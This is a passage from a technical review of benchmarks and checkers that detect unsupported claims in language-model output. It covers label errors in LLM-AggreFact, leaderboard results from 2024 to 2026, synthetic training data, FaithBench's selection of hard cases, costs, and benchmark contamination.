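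Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four language models and found that the errors the models missed most often were details that were true but not in the document, such as the name of the asteroid Ryugu in a summary of an article that didn't name it. When people replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, a model caught 88% of the replacements. It had apparently missed the originals because they were true. Many language models probably share this weakness, so a review that relies on them will tend to miss the same errors. The corrected labels may therefore overstate the accuracy of checkers that accept true claims the document doesn't support.

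Rereading a random sample of labels, including those that every model agrees with, would show how many errors this kind of review misses. When RAGTruth was relabelled, researchers checked 70 such cases and found almost no errors, but that is a small sample from one dataset.

### Label errors and small differences in rank

Random label errors make all checkers look worse and bring their scores closer together, but they don't favour any of them. Any difference that remains is therefore probably real, and may be smaller than the true difference. Systematic errors are more serious because they can change the ranking. For example, if annotators tend to accept summaries that are mostly right, a checker that does the same will score higher than a stricter one that follows the official rule.

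A larger test set reduces sampling uncertainty but doesn't correct bias in the labels, because the new labels would have the same bias. The confidence intervals in most papers don't account for this bias either. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) traced most of the failures it examined to annotation problems, and concluded that differences of less than 5 accuracy points may reflect noisy labels rather than better models. That study covered general fact-checking datasets, so its figure is only a rough guide for grounding benchmarks. Still, correcting a single label in AggreFact-CNN could change which system leads LLM-AggreFact.

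One way to test a ranking is to calculate it with both the original and the corrected labels. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with both sets of labels. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was 0.7 points ahead of o1 with the original labels and 4.2 points behind it with the corrected ones.

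## How well do checkers do now, and do their scores carry over to new text?

In early 2024, when LLM-AggreFact had ten datasets, *MiniCheck* compared 18 checkers on its test set without tuning their thresholds. These are six of them:

| Checker | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
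| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not published | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Flan-T5, trained on entailment data only | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |

MiniCheck-FT5 came within a point of GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. It and the entailment-only checker in the last row both start from Flan-T5-Large, so the 13-point gap between them comes from their training data. The entailment-only checker had 163,000 examples, while MiniCheck-FT5 had 35,000, made up of 21,000 entailment examples that earlier models had got wrong and 14,000 artificial ones.

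### How the artificial examples work

Half of the method starts from a claim and creates documents for it. The sentence about the Tijuana Stadium, with its two facts (over 5,000 people are staying there, and it holds 3,000), went through these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium held 1,500 people and the other that a renovation doubled this.
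3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all four sentences, which supports the whole claim.
4. GPT-4 writes four more documents, each without one of the sentences, and checks that the fact in question no longer follows.
5. A program pairs every document with each fact alone and with the two together.

For a claim with two facts, this gives up to 15 pairs, seven supported and eight not. Because nearly identical documents get opposite labels, a model can't rely on matching names and topics and has to look for both halves of the evidence for every fact.

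The other half of the method starts from documents that people wrote, which makes the text more natural. GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 records which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. GPT-4 also compares each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may support parts of the summary in different words.

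Training on 14,000 artificial examples also improved AlignScore, a checker that had already learned from 4.7 million examples, raising its average from 70.4% to 72.7%. But the artificial documents average fewer than 200 words, so they give a model little practice at searching pages as long as those in WiCE or ClaimVerify.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Bespoke Labs, a company that prepares training data, used the same approach to train a larger model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. The model led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2, when the benchmark's makers announced that they had added RAGTruth as the eleventh dataset. The inclusion of those two competing models dates the announcement to about the second half of 2024.

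It is no longer among the top six. *GauntletScore* recorded the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and checked it again six days later:

| Checker | Developer | Parameters | Average over eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not given | 78.7% |
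| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not given | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

All six come from families of decision models, which appeared in 2026. Like Jev, these models choose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The *GauntletScore* system, which queries two such models and often a third, general model, averages 79.51%. The top scores are too close to pick a winner.

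The 2026 averages include RAGTruth, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 ones. The other ten datasets have as many test items as they did then, which allows a comparison on those (balanced accuracy, in %):

| Test set | GPT-4, 2024 | Best checker on this set, 2024 | nimble-v4-max, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 66.7 | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 76.5 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 71.4 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
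| TofuEval, meetings | 79.9 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| WiCE | 80.4 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | 87.8 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | 67.6 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | 59.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | 83.1 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

The best single checker's score rose by about three points in two and a half years. Two thirds of that gain comes from WiCE, ClaimVerify and LFQA, and scores on the other seven datasets rose by 1.4 points on average. On AggreFact-CNN, MiniCheck-FT5's 69.9% from 2024 still beats all six leaders. The middle column slightly overstates the 2024 results, because choosing the best of 18 checkers for each dataset favors scores that were high partly by chance.

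Language models improved far more than this between 2024 and 2026. Wrong labels probably hide part of the progress in checking, because they limit how high even a perfect checker can score.

### Frontier models and reasoning

Few papers report how the strongest general models do on the benchmark, and those that do use different data and prompts. Do Rosario and Atef gave GPT-6 Astra a short prompt that asked for one of two labels and no written reasoning. It scored 73.8% on their 495 claims, which came from the development data of the eleven datasets. Jev scored 73.3% on the same claims but has 78.7% on the leaderboard, so Astra's score doesn't show that it is worse than the leaderboard's top scorers.

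*GauntletScore* provides a better comparison, using 2,992 claims from the test set. A general frontier model, which the paper doesn't name, scored 79.6% when asked a single question per claim. The full *GauntletScore* system scored 80.0%, and its two decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%. So a general model with a simple prompt seems to do about as well as the best specialised checkers.

Reasoning before answering may raise scores further. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode on the eleven datasets and HoVer:

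| Test set | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 75.5 | 86.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 65.5 | 83.5 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.4 | 88.0 |
| REVEAL | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 84.4 |

Reasoning helped most with summaries and long pages, where a checker has to find a small distortion or search for the evidence. It made little difference on REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, where many of the passages are irrelevant. But a model can do well without a reasoning mode. GPT-4.1, which has none, averaged 83.0, slightly more than the reasoning model o3 at 82.1.

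A higher reasoning setting raised Astra's score only from 73.8% to 74.1%. This is a weak test of whether more reasoning helps, because Astra used a median of only 21 reasoning tokens per claim at that setting.

These twelve-dataset figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. The models in *FaithLens* score between 68 and 81 on ExpertQA, while the leaderboard's top models score about 60%, so the data or the measure must differ. Seo and colleagues' corrected labels raised ExpertQA scores similarly, and *FaithLens* may use them. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a score always depends on both the checker and the benchmark. In their example, a single prediction of which words are unsupported scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit that annotators marked and the measure used.

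*FaithLens* also introduces a checker of the same name, which has 8 billion parameters and did better than o3 and GPT-5.2 in the same tests. Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write explanations for the checker's training examples, and kept only the explanations that made the correct label more likely. They then rewarded the checker for correct verdicts and for explanations good enough to lead a weaker model to the right answer. Unlike the *MiniCheck* models, it gives the user a reason for rejecting a claim.

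### What checking costs

The price of checking claims with a frontier model has hardly changed. GPT-4 cost about $8.30 per 1,000 claims in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 in 2026, or $10.70 with more reasoning. Jev costs about 5 cents per 1,000 claims, and MiniCheck-FT5 cost about 2 cents. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the documents differ in length and the price of a small model depends on the hardware.

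A developer can also combine the two kinds. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that accepts Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence is high and otherwise sends the claim to Astra. It scored 74.1% for $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of Astra's price. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked equally well, for $2.81, so Jev's confidence did not help identify which claims needed a second check. The combination also accepted more unsupported claims than Astra alone (19% against 14%).

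### FaithBench and the choice of hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers on newer text, using 750 summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported spans, and at least two of them labeled each summary. Their independent labels sometimes agreed no better than chance, and agreement rose only after they discussed them.

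The checkers did badly. The best method, RAGAS, scored 62.3% by having GPT-4o check each claim in a summary separately. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries, and MiniCheck-FT5 scored 50.1%, no better than guessing.

Much of this comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. They ran five detectors over a larger collection and kept the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Selecting for disagreement pulls scores towards 50% even when the detectors are good. If two checkers are each right about 90% of summaries and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18% of the summaries. Exactly one of them is right about each of those, so their accuracy on them averages 50%.

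This applies most directly to the detectors used to select FaithBench's summaries, which included GPT-4o. MiniCheck-FT5 wasn't one of them, but the same cases tend to be hard for different checkers. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for difficult summaries. The selection also favours summaries on which the detectors disagreed, so FaithBench leaves out many of the errors that all five missed and isn't a worst case.

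FaithBench also uses a more lenient standard than LLM-AggreFact. It labels details "benign" if they aren't in the source but a reader would accept them as true or reasonable, and it counts them as consistent. A checker that follows LLM-AggreFact's stricter standard loses points for rejecting them. In about 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, removed the benign and questionable cases and ran the same checkers on three older sets of summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries (in %), with the same prompt for both language models:

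| Checker | AggreFact, newest summarisers | RAGTruth, summaries | TofuEval, meetings | FaithBench, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |

Ambiguity therefore explains only a small part of the low scores. A different prompt raised o3-mini to 68.8%, the best result on the clear cases, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B still scored about 24 points lower than on the older sets. The comparison can't separate the effect of newer summarisers from that of choosing disputed cases. Separating them would require a random sample of the newer models' summaries, labelled in the same way.

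It is possible to judge the clear cases. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks, its score rose to 84.0%. Summaries of one article often go wrong in the same places, so the marks probably helped it find the errors. This method is useful for ranking new summarisers on a fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help with a document that nobody has annotated.

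### Other kinds of text

The near tie between small checkers and large models in 2024 doesn't hold on every test set. On Bai and colleagues' set of planted errors, the 7-billion-parameter *MiniCheck* model had a balanced accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-4o and 89.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Language models wrote those errors, which may make them easier for other language models to spot. On FRANK, where the errors are natural, the *MiniCheck* model was only 7 points behind DeepSeek-V3.2.

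A checker can make the opposite kind of mistake on new text. LettuceDetect flagged too little on the relabelled RAGTruth answers, but it flagged too much when *HalluDetect* (2025) tested it on a chatbot that gives legal help to consumers. It caught 97% of the errors there, and only 31% of its flags were right. HHEM-2.1, a checker from Vectara, had similar results (98% and 28%).

The chatbot's replies contain many suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicines. No document supports these, and both checkers flagged them as hallucinations. Most grounding benchmarks contain few such sentences, partly because some of their creators removed anything that didn't make a factual claim. *HalluDetect*'s own method filters out these sentences before checking the rest. With GPT-4o mini, 54% of its flags were correct, and it still caught 94%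 of the errors.

A small trial can reveal this kind of problem before anyone relies on the checker. *MuninAI* tested MiniCheck-FT5 on 120 RAGTruth responses, with an AUROC of 0.70 as the pass mark. The checker passed easily on question answering, the task it was needed for, and only just on the other two tasks, so the paper treats the trial as evidence for question answering alone.

### The same quantity in other units

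Some weaknesses are too narrow to affect a benchmark average. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) trained a small checker to compare quantities in scientific sentences. The checker labelled each summary as correct or as having one of four types of error. It did well on the 1,500 test items and recognised 96.7% of the correct summaries.

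Zhang then rewrote 181 correct summaries with equivalent quantities, for example changing 95 °C to 368.15 K, or 0.5 mol/L to 500 mmol/L. The checker accepted only 36.5% of them. Synonyms, spelled-out units and scientific notation caused far less trouble, so the problem was unit conversion rather than rewording in general.

A program that applies the conversion rules generated more rewritten examples for training. Training on them raised the checker's accuracy on the equivalent quantities to 98.2%, with no loss on the main test. The retrained checker also did slightly better on an outside set of scientific claims.

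The 36.5% is for Zhang's own checker, not for MiniCheck or large language models. Zhang ran those on the main test, where the F1 for recognising correct summaries was 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.96 for GPT-5.5, 0.71 for MiniCheck and 0.35 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Calling every summary correct would score 0.36. The two MiniCheck models normally answer yes or no, so fitting their output to five labels may have lowered their scores. Language models wrote and labelled the test items, although a person agreed with 94% of the labels in a sample of 50.

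Few claims in LLM-AggreFact are likely to need a unit conversion, so a checker could fail all of them and keep its rank on the leaderboard. Someone who checks laboratory reports should therefore test unit conversions separately.

### When the checker has to find the evidence

Niwa and colleagues' tests on Japanese claims, published in October 2026, measure only grounding when the model is given the passage that settles the claim. When the model has to pick out the right web page itself, the tests also measure search, and this widened the gap between models. Annotators found only 7% of the candidate pages useful, so a low score can mean that a model chose the wrong page or that it misread the right one.

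JSFactCheckBench also gives each claim a reference date, which the datasets in LLM-AggreFact don't. Nearly half of its questions have answers that can change, such as whether a headset has a particular app. When Niwa and colleagues told the models the date, only some models' scores changed. The same problem arises whenever a checker for news or company policies uses documents of different ages.

### Training on the benchmark

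The labels in LLM-AggreFact's test set are public, so a model trained since 2024 may have seen them. *GauntletScore* and Do Rosario and Atef both acknowledge they can't rule this out for the commercial models they used. A remembered label would give away the answer, while having seen a source article matters less because the checker receives the article anyway.

Some developers openly train their checkers on benchmark data. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter checker that writes out its reasoning. Its developers trained it on about 24,000 of LLM-AggreFact's development claims, with reasoning written by GPT-4o mini. They dropped the roughly 21% of claims on which GPT-4o mini disagreed with the human label. Vectara likewise trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training data.

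This is legitimate, but a checker trained on claims from the same eleven datasets can learn their quirks, such as ExpertQA's generous labels. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar text. The leaderboard's makers describe its systems as tested "zero-shot", without adjustment to each dataset, but that description poorly fits a checker like *ThinknCheck*'s.

Lighter tuning has a smaller effect, which two papers measured:

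- Do Rosario and Atef's combined system scored 75.8% when they chose its confidence threshold on the claims they scored it on, and 74.1% when they chose it on other claims.
- *GauntletScore*'s rules scored 80.1% on the development claims used to write them, 79.3% on fresh development claims and 79.5% on the test set.

The extra credit was under two points in both cases. But all of these claims come from the same eleven datasets, so the figures don't measure how much either system's score would drop on a new dataset.

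### Errors from old models

All the model-written claims in LLM-AggreFact come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and AggreFact's summarisers are older than ChatGPT. The leaderboard's 2024 announcement described the benchmark as an up-to-date collection of strong models' output, which was reasonable then but is no longer true.

It isn't clear how much this matters for checkers. A wrong number or an invented name is the same error whichever model makes it, but the mix of errors changes, as it did between AggreFact's summarisers and TofuEval's. Newer models make fewer of the obvious errors that are easiest to catch. Checkers' low scores on FaithBench are consistent with harder errors, although the way its examples were selected would have produced low scores anyway. Its ten summarisers date from 2023 and 2024 and are already several generations old.

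Ageing checkers also affect what people believe about new models. Vectara's public leaderboard uses a version of HHEM to estimate how often models hallucinate in summaries. In October 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6% for GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The newer model may add more unsupported material, or its writing style may lead the checker to wrongly flag its summaries more often. Only human labels on those summaries could settle which.
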